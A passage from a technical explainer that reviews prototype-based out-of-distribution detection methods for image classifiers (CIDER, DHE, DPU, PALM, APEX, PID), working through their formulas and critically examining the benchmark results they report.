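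*HYPO* (2024), which uses the same term to help classifiers cope with covariate shift, describes minimising it as maximum-likelihood estimation under the vMF distribution. The likelihood is that of the labels given the embeddings, so the embeddings need not follow the distribution, and in CIDER's case they probably don't. A τ of 0.1 means a κ of 10, which in 128 dimensions gives a very loose cluster. A typical embedding would lie about 85 degrees from the mean direction, because most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is nearly at right angles to any given direction. On CIFAR-10, Ming and colleagues measured an average of about 21 degrees, so although the vMF model motivates the loss, it doesn't predict how wide the trained clusters will be.

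### The dispersion loss

The compactness loss also separates the classes to some extent, because an embedding close to two prototypes can't have a high probability of belonging to either class. This effect soon weakens as the prototypes move apart. With two classes whose prototypes are 60 degrees apart, an embedding exactly on its own prototype already has a loss below 0.01. *Towards One-for-All Foundation Model for Attributed Graph Clustering* (2026), which uses the same pair of losses to group the nodes of a network, warns that compactness alone doesn't stop the prototypes from collapsing into a small region of the sphere.

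CIDER therefore adds a second loss that involves only the C prototypes:

L_dis = (1/C) Σ_i log [ (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(μ_i·μ_j / τ) ]

The exponential makes the closest pairs matter most. Suppose the cat prototype has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to dog and 0 to truck, which makes the cat's term in the sum 8.3. Lowering the similarity to truck to −0.4 leaves the term at 8.3, while lowering the similarity to dog to 0.5 reduces it to 4.3.

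Ming and colleagues expect this separation to help because they think unfamiliar inputs tend to lie between the known clusters. In their example, a fox that lands between the cat and dog prototypes is far from both if those two are far apart. This placement is an assumption that neither loss can enforce, since both use only the known classes.

The complete loss is L_dis + λL_comp. Ming and colleagues set λ to 2 to make the two terms similar in size at the start of training, and they report fairly stable results for values from 0.5 to 2.

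### Moving averages

The embedding changes with every training step, so the prototypes have to change too. CIDER updates them with an exponential moving average (EMA). Each time the network processes an image of class c, the method mixes the new embedding into the old prototype and scales the result back to length one:

μ_c ← normalise(αμ_c + (1 − α)z)

Take the prototype (1, 0), the new embedding (0.6, 0.8) and an α of 0.95. The mixture is

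0.95 × (1, 0) + 0.05 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.98, 0.04)

This vector has a length of 0.981, and dividing by that length gives (0.999, 0.041). The embedding was 53 degrees away from the old prototype, and the prototype has turned about 2.3 degrees toward it, so one odd picture has little effect. With an α of 0.5, the prototype would turn 26.6 degrees, half the angle between them.

Unless the result is scaled back to length one, a widely spread class gets a shorter prototype than a compact class, and therefore lower probabilities.

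Even with an α of 0.95, a CIDER prototype reflects a fairly small number of recent images, because the updates are frequent. According to the published pseudocode, CIDER updates a prototype after every embedding, and each batch contains 512 images in two randomly altered versions. On CIFAR-10 that is about 100 embeddings per class, so less than 1% of the old prototype (0.95¹⁰⁰) remains after a batch. On CIFAR-100, Ming and colleagues got their best results with an α of 0.5. A batch there has about ten embeddings per class, and the last five determine about 97% of the prototype.

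The dispersion loss affects the prototypes only indirectly. Its formula contains no embeddings, and the prototypes are not weights that training adjusts. The loss can change the network only through the new embeddings that the latest updates have mixed into the prototypes. The changed network then produces embeddings that move the prototypes.

### Detection after training

CIDER uses its prototypes for training, not for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Ming and colleagues detect those inputs with the k-NN score by default, setting k to 300 for CIFAR-100, and also test Mahalanobis distance. They train a separate linear classifier to predict labels from the normalised embeddings before the projection head. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 75.4%, compared with 74.6% for ordinary cross-entropy training. An engineer who uses the k-NN score can therefore discard the prototypes after training but has to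 store the training embeddings.

The choice of score affected the results less than the training did. Ming and colleagues compared CIDER with the supervised contrastive loss (SupCon), which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away, one pair at a time. Earlier researchers had combined SupCon with Mahalanobis distance (SSD+) and with the k-NN score (KNN+). The table gives the average FPR95 over five OOD test sets for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100.

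| Score | SupCon training | CIDER training |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 67.16% (SSD+) | 44.39% |
| k-NN | 60.22% (KNN+) | 46.89% |

The softmax baseline on an ordinary network missed 83.12% of unfamiliar images. These were strong results in 2022, but even the best method missed more than two in five. The results are also slightly optimistic, because the α of 0.5 gave the lowest average of the several values Ming and colleagues tried on the same five test sets, although they report competitive results across a wide range of values.

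### Results on individual test sets

The averages combine very different results, so the next table gives the AUROC on each test set. It includes a version of CIDER that Ming and colleagues trained with the compactness loss alone. All the CIDER and KNN+ figures use the k-NN score.

| OOD test set | Softmax baseline | KNN+ | Compactness only | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 79.80% | 92.78% | 91.33% | 95.16% |
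| Places365 | 74.21% | 77.58% | 79.63% | 73.43% |
| LSUN | 75.28% | 89.30% | 85.75% | 96.33% |
| iSUN | 74.51% | 82.69% | 84.45% | 82.98% |
| Textures | 72.53% | 88.35% | 87.21% | 90.42% |
| Average | 75.27% | 86.14% | 85.67% | 87.67% |

On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, CIDER had a lower AUROC than the softmax baseline but a somewhat better FPR95, at 79.6% compared with 84.4%. It therefore missed fewer of these images at the usual threshold but ranked them worse overall. Its AUROC averaged 73.0% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so the evidence doesn't show that CIDER is reliably worse than the baseline on Places365. It also doesn't show a clear benefit from CIDER's elaborate training method there.

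The dispersion loss seems to be responsible. Adding it to the compactness loss lowered the AUROC by 6.2 points on Places365 and 1.5 points on iSUN, and raised it on the other three datasets. The average rose by two points, which is why Ming and colleagues call dispersion the key to OOD detection. But the AUROC on LSUN rose by 10.6 points, and without LSUN the average would have fallen very slightly. LSUN also accounts for about half of CIDER's lead over KNN+ in average FPR95. LSUN, Places365 and iSUN all consist of scene photographs, so their subject matter doesn't explain why dispersion helped on one and hurt on the other two.

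Training with the dispersion loss alone failed, because without the compactness loss nothing moves an image's embedding toward the prototype of its own class. The AUROC was 54%, and the classifier labelled 2% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, when guessing would get 1%.

None of the five test sets is a standard near-OOD test for CIFAR-100. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) classifies most test sets in the research literature as far-OOD. Its near-OOD tests for CIFAR-100 use CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs look much more like the training data. CIDER's CIFAR-100 results therefore give little evidence of whether it can detect inputs like the fox that motivated its dispersion loss.

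### The angles between classes

Ming and colleagues also measured the geometry that each training method produces. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, they computed the average angle between prototypes of different classes, the average angle between test images and their own class's prototype, and how much larger the average angle to the nearest prototype is for OOD images than for ID images.

| Training loss | Between classes | Within a class | Extra angle, OOD images |
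|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° |
| SupCon | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° |

The clusters are only slightly tighter under CIDER than under SupCon, but they are 12 degrees farther apart. OOD images also lie much farther from the prototypes, which supports the idea that spreading the classes out makes room for unfamiliar inputs. The gap is smallest for CIFAR-100, the OOD set most similar to the training data, where it grows from 23.9 degrees with SupCon to 31.4 with CIDER.

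Detection improved far less than the angles did. With Mahalanobis distance, CIDER's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 12.95% and SSD+'s was 14.56%. CIDER's AUROC was slightly lower, at 97.26% compared with 97.38%. The two comparisons differ in one test set, because the detection average includes Places365 while the angle comparison includes CIFAR-100. Average angles are also a poor guide to errors in general, because a detector makes its mistakes where the most unusual ID images overlap with the OOD images closest to a prototype. Moving most of the OOD images from far away to even farther away doesn't change that overlap.

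### Recomputed and learned prototypes

The most direct alternative to a moving average is to recompute every class mean from the full training set, for instance once per epoch (one pass through the training data). This gives an exact average that doesn't depend on the last few images. But it requires an extra pass each time, and the means go out of date as soon as the network's weights change. Ming and colleagues rejected it as too slow.

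An engineer can also compute new prototypes from each batch, as *Towards One-for-All Foundation Model for Attributed Graph Clustering* does with its training graphs. That method trains on many artificial graphs with different numbers of groups, so a prototype from one graph would have no meaning in the next. For a classifier with fixed classes, each batch must contain enough images of every class to average, which is impossible with 1,000 classes and a batch of 512.

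A third option makes the prototypes trainable, so that gradient descent adjusts them together with the network's weights. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, use a method of this type. Its loss has two terms:

L = −Σ_i log [ exp(−τ‖z_i − m_c(i)‖²) / Σ_k exp(−τ‖z_i − m_k‖²) ] + (λ/N) Σ_i ‖z_i − m_c(i)‖²

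The first term makes the correct prototype m closer than the others. If all vectors had length one, it would be a version of CIDER's compactness loss, because squared distance and cosine similarity would then be equivalent. In this formula, though, a larger τ makes the probabilities sharper. The second term pulls each embedding toward its prototype regardless of how far away the others are.

Trainable prototypes can respond directly to a dispersion loss, but their final positions depend more on where they start than those of prototypes updated as moving averages. Ming and colleagues trained CIDER on CIFAR-10 three times with each kind. The average FPR95 was about five points lower with moving averages, at 12.6%, and it varied less between runs. Three runs are few, but a difference this large is probably real for that network and dataset.

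Genç and colleagues found that learned prototypes did not beat ordinary cross-entropy training. They trained a ResNet-18 with four losses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, five times each. Cross-entropy gave the most consistent AUROC on near-OOD and far-OOD tests, although the other losses were competitive in some settings. Genç and colleagues did not test CIDER, and their prototype loss has no dispersion term.

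Genç and colleagues' scoring method may also have hurt the prototype network's results. They converted the distances into softmax probabilities and used either the largest probability or the entropy as the score. Softmax keeps only the differences between the distances, so an input far from every prototype can still score as familiar. They acknowledge that they compared pairs of training loss and score, and that the losses alone might rank differently.

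### Prototypes fixed before training

Zou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid updating the prototypes during training. They argue that CIDER's dispersion loss can get stuck in a local optimum, where no small change improves the prototypes even though a better arrangement exists. Their method, DHE, works in three steps.

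1. Average the embeddings of each class to get the initial prototypes.
2. Adjust the prototypes by gradient descent, without touching the network, until they are as far apart as possible.
3. Freeze them, and train the network with a compactness loss to place each image near its prototype.

The target in the second step is a cosine similarity of 1/(1 − K) between every pair of K prototypes. For two classes this is −1, which means the prototypes point in opposite directions. For ten classes it is −1/9, which corresponds to an angle of 96.4 degrees, and for 100 classes the angle is 90.6 degrees. CIDER's average angle of 87.5 degrees on CIFAR-10 was therefore not far below the maximum for ten classes.

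On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34 and the k-NN score, DHE had an average FPR95 of 43.5%, compared with 48.9% for CIDER in the same experiments. About two points of that difference come from CIDER doing worse here than the 46.9% that Ming and colleagues reported. DHE also trained faster, taking 50 seconds per epoch compared with 131 for CIDER. Zou and colleagues attribute CIDER's slower training to its continual prototype updates, which Ming and colleagues had chosen to save computation.

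The proofs support DHE less strongly than its results do. Zou and colleagues state that the false positive rate is proportional to the average distance within classes divided by the average distance between classes. Both averages describe only the known classes, but how often a detector misses OOD inputs also depends on where the network places them.

They also prove that the sum of squared distances between prototypes has a maximum, but wrongly claim that only the evenly spaced arrangement reaches it. Four prototypes also reach it when they form two coinciding pairs at opposite points on the sphere, which would make the two classes in each pair indistinguishable. DHE avoids this because its loss sets a separate target for each pair of prototypes.

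Even spacing also limits the number of classes. A sphere in d dimensions has room for at most d + 1 equally spaced directions, so 128 dimensions are enough for 100 classes but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. CIDER and DHE both used a subset of 100 ImageNet classes for their larger experiments. Even spacing also places cats as far from dogs as from trucks, regardless of how similar the images are.

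All these methods represent each class with a single direction. *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) extends the vMF model to several prototypes per class.

### Dynamic Prototype Updating

A plain moving average gives every new embedding the same weight, even when the example is unusual or mislabelled. Dynamic Prototype Updating (*DPU*; Li, Gong and colleagues, 2024; CVPR 2025) makes the weight depend on how consistent the class looks in the current batch. It is for classifiers of human actions that combine several kinds of input, such as video frames and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves.

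For each class in a batch, DPU averages the N embeddings to get H and calculates V, the variance of their contrastive losses. V is high if some examples fit the class much worse than others. The prototype P then changes as follows:

P ← βP + (1 − β) · [1 / (γ + V·N)] · (H − P)

Li, Gong and colleagues set β to 0.8 and γ, which prevents division by zero, to one millionth. Suppose a batch contains three clips of someone running. If V is 0.5, the factor in square brackets is 0.67 and the prototype moves by about 13% of the difference between H and P. If V is 5, it moves by only 1.3%, so a batch with outliers has little influence on the prototype.

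The dependence on N is harder to justify. An average over many clips is more reliable than an average over few, but the formula gives it a smaller weight. Li, Gong and colleagues explain that this weighting speeds up adaptation when few samples are available.

The printed formula can't be exactly what their program computes. Its weights on the old and new vectors add to 0.8, rather than 1 as in an ordinary moving average. A prototype that already matched the batch average would therefore shrink by a fifth at every update, and the paper describes no normalisation to restore its length. If a class has only one clip in the batch, its variance is zero and the factor becomes one million.

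Unlike CIDER, DPU uses the prototypes to adjust an earlier training method. That method relies on the finding that predictions from video and from optical flow tend to agree on familiar clips and disagree on unfamiliar ones. It trains networks to exaggerate the disagreement, which made the classifier less accurate on typical examples. DPU gives this objective less weight for clips close to their class prototype, multiplying it by 1 − sigmoid(z·P), where the sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. It also blends the prototypes of neighbouring classes into artificial outliers and trains the network to make uncertain predictions on them. For detection, DPU uses existing scores, and Li, Gong and colleagues tried nine of them.

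DPU improved most of these scores compared with ordinary training, but its advantage over the earlier method was smaller. One test used 25 action classes from the HMDB51 video collection for training and the other 26 as near-OOD inputs. With a score computed from the logits, the FPR95 was 43.4% after ordinary training, 36.4% with the earlier method and 35.1% with DPU. In a similar test on another collection, UCF101, the figures were 22.5%, 6.5% and 7.5%, so DPU was slightly worse than the earlier method.

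Their most striking figure is an FPR95 of 0.01%, for a classifier trained on HMDB51 and tested on clips from Kinetics-600. The embeddings came from a frozen video network pretrained on Kinetics-600, the same dataset as the supposedly unfamiliar clips, so the result is weak evidence that the method can detect material new to the whole system. Every method in the comparison had this advantage, and the earlier one still missed 9.2% of the Kinetics clips.

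Li, Gong and colleagues did not compare their update rule with a plain moving average, so the source of the improvement is unclear. They did compare the prototype-dependent push with a fixed one. On UCF101, with Mahalanobis distance as the score, the best fixed setting gave an FPR95 of 6.9% and DPU gave 6.6%. On Kinetics-600 the figures were 92.5% and 89.3%, so DPU still missed about nine in ten unfamiliar clips. DPU stops updating when training ends, whereas *DynProto* (2026) builds prototypes of unfamiliar inputs while the classifier is in use.

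## How many prototypes a class needs

A single prototype works badly for a class with two distinct appearances, such as the lapdogs and wolfhounds in the earlier example. Suppose the two groups are the same size, with lapdog embeddings centred at (−3, 0) and wolfhound embeddings centred at (3, 0). Every dog is within 1 of its group's centre. The average of all the dog embeddings is then (0, 0), which is far from every dog. The table gives the distances for two dogs and two unfamiliar animals.

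| Input | Embedding | Distance to (0, 0) | Distance to nearest group centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapdog | (−3, 1) | 3.16 | 1.00 |
| Wolfhound | (4, 0) | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Fox | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| Rabbit | (0, 3) | 3.00 | 4.24 |

With one prototype at (0, 0) and a threshold distance of 3.5, the detector accepts the fox and the rabbit and rejects the wolfhound. No threshold accepts both dogs and rejects both unfamiliar animals, because the fox and the rabbit lie closer to the prototype than either dog does. With a prototype at the centre of each group, any threshold between 1 and 3.16 accepts both dogs and flags the fox and the rabbit. Mahalanobis distance doesn't fix this problem with a single prototype, because an input exactly at the class mean has a distance of zero whatever the covariance matrix.

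Training with CIDER's compactness loss pulls the embeddings of lapdogs and wolfhounds toward the same direction, but it doesn't always close the gap. *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that some CIFAR-100 images had a cosine similarity of almost zero to the nearest CIDER prototype.

### Six prototypes per class

The same paper introduced PALM in 2024. By default, PALM gives every class six prototypes on the 128-dimensional sphere that CIDER uses, and models the class as a mixture of von Mises-Fisher distributions:

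p(z | c) = Σ_k w_k Z(κ) exp(κ p_k·z), summed over the prototypes p_k of class c

The weight w_k measures how strongly an image belongs to prototype k. For each batch of training images, PALM goes through four steps.

1. Compute the embeddings and divide each image's weight among the prototypes of its class.
2. Keep each image's five largest weights and set the sixth to zero.
3. Move each prototype toward the weighted sum of its images, using a moving average.
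4. Adjust the network with one loss that pulls images toward their prototypes and another that compares the prototypes with each other.

Without a constraint, the first step could assign every image in the class to one prototype and leave the other five unused. PALM prevents this with the Sinkhorn procedure, which starts from a table with a row for each prototype and a column for each image of the class in the batch. Each entry is exp(similarity / 0.05), so raising the cosine similarity by 0.1 multiplies the entry by 7.4. In each of three rounds, the procedure rescales the rows so that all prototypes have the same total, then the columns so that all images have the same total.

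Take two prototypes and two images with these starting entries:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype A | 8 | 2 |
| Prototype B | 1 | 1 |

Without balancing, A would get 89% of image 1 and 67% of image 2. After balancing, A gets 67% of image 1 and 33% of image 2, and B gets the rest. Image 2 is more similar to A than to B, but most of it now goes to B because image 1 fits A even better.

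Assigning the same number of images to each prototype suits a class whose varieties are equally common. If the dog class has six prototypes and only one dog in ten is a wolfhound, no prototype can represent only wolfhounds, because each has to take a sixth of the images.

PALM's moving average changes the prototypes much more slowly than CIDER's. It keeps 99.9% of the old prototype at each update so that an image's assignment stays much the same from one batch to the next.

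The loss that compares prototypes pushes those of different classes apart and pulls those of the same class together. Removing it raised the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 28.0% to 33.8%. However, pulling the lapdog and wolfhound prototypes together works partly against the purpose of a mixture.

PALM uses its prototypes only in training. For detection, its default score is the Mahalanobis distance, computed from the embedding before the projection head, and the usual version of that score has one mean per class. The experiments therefore test whether training with several prototypes improves the embedding, but not a detector that itself measures distances to several prototypes, as in the dog example.

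On the five OOD test sets that Ming and colleagues used for CIFAR-100, PALM's figure was 28.0%, compared with 40.9% for CIDER in the same paper. With the k-NN score, PALM's figure was 30.2%. Several prototypes per class did better than one. The extra prototypes added little training time, and PALM took 20 seconds per epoch, compared with 24 for CIDER.

The advantage was less clear on other training data. On CIFAR-10, PALM missed 15.0% of OOD inputs and CIDER missed 13.0%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, PALM missed 33.2%, while SSD+, which uses no prototypes in training, missed 32.4%. PALM had the higher AUROC in both comparisons, so it separated OOD inputs from in-distribution ones better overall, but not at the usual threshold.

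The PALM paper also reports that images lie closer to their nearest prototype under PALM than under CIDER. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding prototypes shortens that distance even if no embedding moves. The paper acknowledges one limitation, that the number of prototypes is chosen by hand and is the same for every class.

### Choosing the number before training

Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a further problem with giving every class six prototypes. When they trained PALM on CIFAR-100, 55 of the 600 prototypes nearly coincided with one from another class, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Most came from similar classes, such as leopard and tiger, rose and tulip, or bus and train. An embedding close to such a pair fits both classes equally well.

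Their method, APEX, chooses a separate number for each class by minimum description length. According to this principle, the best model is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data, including the description of the model itself. More clusters fit the data more closely but take more numbers to describe. APEX approximates the total length with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

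BIC(k) = N(k) ln n − 2 ln L(k)

Here n is the number of images in the class, N(k) the number of parameters in a mixture of k Gaussians, and L(k) the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting mixture. Before training, APEX runs the images of each class through DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, and fits mixtures with different values of k to the resulting embeddings. It then uses the k with the lowest BIC as the number of prototypes for that class.

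CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so an extra parameter has to raise ln L by at least ½ ln 500, or 3.1, to be worth including. If the embeddings have 768 dimensions and each Gaussian has a mean and a variance for each dimension, a second Gaussian adds 1,537 parameters, including its mixture weight. It would have to raise ln L by about 4,800, or nearly 10 per image, so small differences within a class don't justify a second prototype.

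The number of prototypes per class comes from DINOv2's embedding, but the prototypes are in the embedding of the network that APEX trains afterwards. That network may group the images differently, and its training can merge groups that are separate in DINOv2's embedding.

APEX also uses what it learned about the prototypes when it scores a new input. The quality Q of a prototype is the sum of two terms:

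- cohesion, the average cosine similarity between the prototype and the images assigned to it
- separation, 1 minus the highest cosine similarity to a prototype of another class

APEX combines the qualities of a class's prototypes into a confidence value, and divides the squared Mahalanobis distance d² to the class mean by a factor that grows with it:

Conf(c) = τ ln Σ_k exp(Q_k / τ)

S(x) = −min_c d²(z, μ_c) / [1 + 0.5 Conf(c)]

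For a class with one prototype, Conf(c) equals Q. A squared distance of 16 shrinks to 10 if Q is 1.2 and to 11.4 if Q is 0.8. Good prototypes therefore widen the region the detector accepts. Peng, Zhou and colleagues argue that the model's judgement is more reliable around such classes. But the images of a cohesive class lie close together, so a smaller region would hold them.

The formula also gives a class higher confidence when it has more prototypes. With τ at 1, four prototypes, each with a Q of 1.2, give a confidence of 2.59 and reduce the same squared distance to 7.0, although none of them is better than the single one. The distance is still measured to one mean per class, so an input in the middle of a gap between two groups still gets a distance of zero.

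### Splitting and removing prototypes

In *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) let the number of prototypes per class change during training. Their method, PID, uses PALM's losses and Sinkhorn assignment. It trains for 500 epochs, splitting prototypes from epoch 200 to 250 and removing them from epoch 250 to 300. After any change, it waits five epochs so that the network can adapt.

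PID splits a prototype when its images are too spread out. The spread is the average squared distance of the n_k images from their own mean m_k:

v_k = (1/n_k) Σ ‖z_i − m_k‖²

PID splits prototype k in two, along the direction in which its images vary most, if its spread, v_k, stays above twice the average spread of all the prototypes in the class. For example, if five prototypes each have a spread of 0.1 and the sixth stays at 0.3, the average is 0.133 and the limit is 0.267, so PID splits the sixth.

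This rule compares a prototype's spread only with the average for its class. If a class has one prototype, that prototype's spread is the average, so it can't exceed twice the average. If a class has two, twice the average is the sum of both spreads, which neither can exceed. A class with one or two prototypes therefore never splits, however varied its images are. The single dog prototype at (0, 0) would stay where it is.

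To decide which prototypes to remove, PID computes a boundary score, with distance meaning 1 minus the cosine similarity:

B = (distance to the nearest prototype of another class) / (distance to the nearest other prototype of the same class)

PID removes a prototype if its score B is below 2.5. A leopard prototype that is 0.2 away from a tiger prototype and 0.1 away from another leopard prototype has a score of 2, so PID removes it. If the tiger prototype were 0.4 away, the score would be 4 and PID would keep the leopard prototype.

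A prototype can also score low because it is far from the rest of its own class. Suppose a wolfhound prototype is 60 degrees from the nearest lapdog prototype and at right angles to every other class. The distances are 0.5 and 1, so B is again 2 and PID removes the prototype, although no other class is near. Peng, Yu and colleagues treat a low score as a sign of a blurred class boundary, but here the rule would remove the kind of prototype that a mixture is supposed to add.

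On CIFAR-100, the number of prototypes rose to 726, then fell to 168, an average of 1.7 per class. If no class lost all its prototypes, at least 32 of the 100 classes ended with exactly one. The published formulas don't cover a class with only one prototype, because the boundary score and the loss between prototypes both require a second prototype of the same class.

PALM did better with several prototypes than with one, yet PID trained for its last 200 epochs with fewer than two per class. These results may be compatible, because extra prototypes could help early in training, while a class still has separate groups, and become redundant once the losses have drawn those groups together. Neither paper tests this explanation, but if it is right, the number of prototypes a class needs depends on the embedding as much as on the variety of the images.

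### Results on CIFAR-100

Both 2026 papers compare their methods with the same PALM results, which are worse than those in the original PALM paper. The table gives FPR95 for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100.

| OOD test set | PALM, original paper | PALM, 2026 papers | APEX | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.29% | 3.03% | 3.27% | 2.08% |
| Places365 | 64.66% | 67.80% | 63.97% | 65.75% |
| LSUN | 9.86% | 10.58% | 9.69% | 8.78% |
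| iSUN | 28.71% | 41.56% | 28.24% | 18.48% |
| Textures | 33.56% | 44.06% | 33.31% | 31.26% |
| Reported average | 28.02% | 33.41% | 29.32% | 25.27% |

PID's average of 25.27% is about eight points below the 33.41% that Peng, Yu and colleagues report for PALM, but less than three points below PALM's original result. About three quarters of that smaller lead comes from iSUN. PALM's results also vary between runs. Its paper reports an average of 31.3% over three runs, although its figures for the five test sets average 29.1%.

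Both papers also include diversified multi-prototype learning (DMPL), from *Enhancing out-of-distribution detection via diversified multi-prototype contrastive learning* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025). According to Peng, Yu and colleagues, DMPL combines coarse and fine prototypes to create gaps between the subgroups of a class, where unfamiliar inputs should be easier to detect. It uses a fixed number of prototypes, and its average FPR95 was 35.93%.

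APEX's reported average doesn't match its five figures in the table, which average 27.7%. The version that adapts the number of prototypes but leaves out the quality weighting has the same problem. Its reported average is 30.1%, but its five figures average 28.1%. Each of those five is higher than PALM's original figure for the same test set, by at most 0.12 points, so adapting the number of prototypes brought no improvement over PALM's original results.

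Peng, Zhou and colleagues tested whether each class needs the number of prototypes that BIC chooses for it. They shuffled these numbers among the classes, so that a varied class might get few prototypes and a uniform class many. The average FPR95 was 30.8% with the shuffled numbers and 30.1% with the original ones. The standard deviation with the original numbers was 1.3 points, so the difference could easily be chance. However, shuffling raised the number of prototypes that coincided with another class from zero to 18.

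The count of zero depends on the cutoff, a cosine similarity of 0.99, which corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees. In APEX's embedding, the closest pair of prototypes from different classes had a similarity of 0.987, or about 9 degrees. The classes are better separated than under PALM, where some prototypes coincided, but prototypes of similar classes can still be very close.

The quality weighting lowered APEX's reported average by another 0.8 points. Peng, Zhou and colleagues also applied it to CIDER, whose FPR95 fell from 47.0% to 43.4%. But they also replaced CIDER's k-NN score with a Mahalanobis distance, and Ming and colleagues had already reached 44.4% with the plain Mahalanobis score, so the weighting probably accounts for only about one point of the improvement.

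On the ImageNet subset, APEX had an FPR95 of 32.43%, which is lower than PALM's but practically equal to the 32.35% reported for SSD+ in PALM's paper. APEX's comparison does not include SSD+.

### Sensitivity to settings

PID's result depends heavily on the factor in its splitting rule. Peng, Yu and colleagues tried six values:

| Splitting factor | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
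| Average FPR95 | 34.71% | 33.44% | 36.70% | 25.27% | 38.56% | 42.17% |

Changing the factor from 2.0 by 0.1 in either direction worsens the result by more than 11 points. At every value except 2.0, PID did worse than the 33.41% it reports for PALM, though only slightly at 1.8. Nothing in the method explains why 2.0 is so much better than both its neighbours. If the factor were too low at 1.9 and too high at 2.1, one would expect a shallow dip between them.

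The removal threshold shows a milder version of the same pattern. As the threshold increased from 2.3 to 2.7 in steps of 0.1, the FPR95 was 29.2%, 31.1%, 25.3%, 32.9% and 29.0%. Peng, Yu and colleagues call this robust, although moving the threshold from 2.5 to 2.6 raises the FPR95 by more than seven points. They describe the waiting period after each change as extremely sensitive, and name adaptive thresholds as future work.

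The best value in both series equals the headline result, 25.27%, so these experiments used the same five OOD test sets as the main comparison. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of OOD images for choosing the settings, so the choice of 2.0 and 2.5 probably relied on test results, which makes the headline figure optimistic. Its standard deviation of 1.43 points covers repeated runs with the chosen settings but not the uncertainty from choosing them. An engineer who has only ID data can't search for such a narrow optimum, so the neighbouring values are a better guide to what PID would achieve.

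In another experiment, PID without splitting and removal should have behaved much like PALM, but its FPR95 was 43.0%, nearly ten points worse than the PALM result in the same paper. Splitting alone brought it down to 34.4% and removal alone to 41.2%. Both rules helped, but they were added to an unusually weak version of the method, and the paper doesn't explain why it was weak.

PALM also has a sensitive setting, the temperature τ in the loss that pulls images toward prototypes. Its FPR95 was 28.0% at τ = 0.1, but 49.7% at 0.05 and 52.9% at 0.2. However, halving or doubling τ is a much larger change than adjusting a splitting factor by 5%, and Ming and colleagues had already used 0.1 for CIDER.

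### Unfamiliar photographs that resemble the training data

The gains on these five test sets don't carry over to near-OOD images from CIFAR-10. The next table uses the figures from Peng, Yu and colleagues for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 as OOD | FPR95, CIFAR-10 as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 76.30% | 88.06% |
| KNN+ | 75.91% | 84.12% |
| CIDER | 73.30% | 84.87% |
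| PALM | 70.21% | 89.59% |
| PID | 67.71% | 90.02% |

With CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images, AUROC falls as methods use prototypes in more elaborate ways. PID, the best method on the five earlier test sets, separates familiar from unfamiliar images much less well than the baseline, the softmax score of an ordinary network, and it fails to flag nine in ten CIFAR-10 images. PALM's AUROC in its original paper was 72.3%, also below the baseline.

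PID nevertheless has the best average AUROC in its near-OOD comparison, at 80.0% over four test sets. That lead depends on ImageNet-RESIZE, where PID reached 96.0%, compared with 80.4% on ImageNet-FIX. Both sets consist of ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR size, but by different procedures, so PID probably responds partly to traces of the resizing. Without ImageNet-RESIZE, PID's average AUROC is 74.7% and KNN+'s is 77.1%, though PID still has the lower FPR95, at 78.4% compared with 81.5%. APEX's main near-OOD table gives separate results for the two ImageNet sets but not for CIFAR-10.

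PALM's results on the OpenOOD benchmark show the same contrast between far-OOD and near-OOD inputs. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, PALM had a higher AUROC than the softmax baseline on far-OOD inputs (93.0% vs. 77.8%) but a lower one on near-OOD inputs (76.9% vs. 80.3%). With CIFAR-10 as the training set, PALM did better than the baseline on near-OOD inputs (93.0% vs. 88.0%), so a mixture of prototypes doesn't always make images similar to the training data harder to detect.

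## Prototypes updated while the classifier is in use

The prototypes described so far are fixed after training, but the inputs may keep changing. If a hospital buys a new scanner, images of familiar conditions may lie farther from prototypes computed from the old scanner's images. A detector with fixed prototypes and a fixed threshold then raises more false alarms.

In a single-author preprint, *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) measured a similar effect in 96 settings across images, text and documents. The thresholds were chosen on training data to flag 10% of familiar inputs, but the detectors flagged 19.4% of familiar test inputs. Part of this increase was probably because the networks had already seen the training data, rather than because the world had changed. Shifting the stored embeddings to the new average recovered none of the loss, because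 the test embeddings differed in spread rather than position. Prototypes that followed the class averages would probably not have helped either.

The network can change too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) tested detectors on networks that keep learning after their initial training. The performance of scores that rely on stored statistics of the embeddings, such as Mahalanobis distance, varied with the training method. Simple scores computed from the logits were the strongest and most consistent.

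When inputs change, an engineer can either move the prototypes of the known classes to follow them, or build prototypes of the unfamiliar inputs and flag any input that lies close to those prototypes.

### Moving the prototypes of known classes

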